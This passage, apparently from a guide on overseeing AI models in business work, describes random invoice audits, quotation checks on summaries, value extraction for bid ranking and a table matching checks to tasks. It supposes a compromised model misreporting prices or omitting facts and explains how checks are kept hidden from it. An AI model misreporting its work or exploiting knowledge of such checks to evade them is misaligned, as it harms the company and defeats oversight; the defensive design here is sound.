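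A false invoice for €46,000 would always get a check. The supplier could split it into 46 invoices for €1,000, each with a 5% chance, but all of them would escape only

0.95⁴⁶ ≈ 9%

of the time. Splitting the amount further hardly helps, because each invoice gets a smaller chance of a check but there are more of them. The clerk still has to recognize the fraud, which means comparing the invoice with the order and the delivery record. A separate program should make the random choice after the model has given its verdict, so that the model can't take it into account.

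### Getting more from a summary

The company can ask for summaries that give a page number and an exact quotation for each claim. A short program can confirm that each quotation is on the cited page, and a person can check whether a few of the quotations support their claims. This catches invented sources and makes distorted claims easier to spot.

To catch omissions, the company could fix a list of questions that every summary must answer, such as what share of deliveries arrived late. The model could answer "The report doesn't say", but that would be false if the table on page 31 gives the figure. Someone could then read a few randomly chosen reports in full and answer the same questions before looking at the model's answers. The list will miss anything nobody thought to ask about.

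A similar change works for rankings. The company can have the model extract the price, delivery time and guarantee from each bid instead of asking it which bid is best. An ordinary program then scores the bids using weights the company has set, and a clerk checks the extracted values for the leading bids and a few of the rejected ones. A compromised model can still misreport a price, but it can't favour a supplier through a vague overall judgement.

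Sometimes the work is better done without the model. Artsi and colleagues describe a comparison in which established clinical software found 280 relevant drug interactions in patients' medication lists, while GPT-4 found 80. If a maintained database already holds the answer, looking it up is more reliable and doesn't require trusting whoever trained the model.

### Matching the check to the task

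| Task | Possible harm | Reversible? | Check | Decision kept from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting routine letters | An awkward or misleading letter | Yes, before sending | The sender reads it | Sending the letter |
| Summarizing suppliers' reports | A manager overlooks a problem | Usually, until someone signs a contract | Fixed questions, exact quotations, some full readings | Renewing or ending a contract |
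| Ranking bids | A worse supplier wins | Difficult after signing | Hide names, check extracted values, calculate the score separately | Choosing the criteria and their weights |
| Screening invoices | The company pays a false invoice | Often not | Match orders and deliveries, audit by amount | Changing bank details, releasing large payments |
| Writing database queries | A wrong figure, or a leak | A figure yes, a leak no | Restrict queries, show results directly | Deciding who may see which records |
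| Writing code | An intruder gets in | Often not | Tests, scanners, verification of critical parts | Releasing code to the live system |

A rejection can do lasting harm even though no money is paid. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. If the company's model wrongly rejects an honest new supplier, other companies' models may well do the same, so a person should check a sample of the rejections too.

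A person who makes a decision in place of the model also needs evidence other than the model's output. A manager who approves a €46,000 payment after reading only the model's one-line explanation has in practice let the model decide. She needs to see the order, the delivery record and the bank account on file, and to have enough time to compare them.
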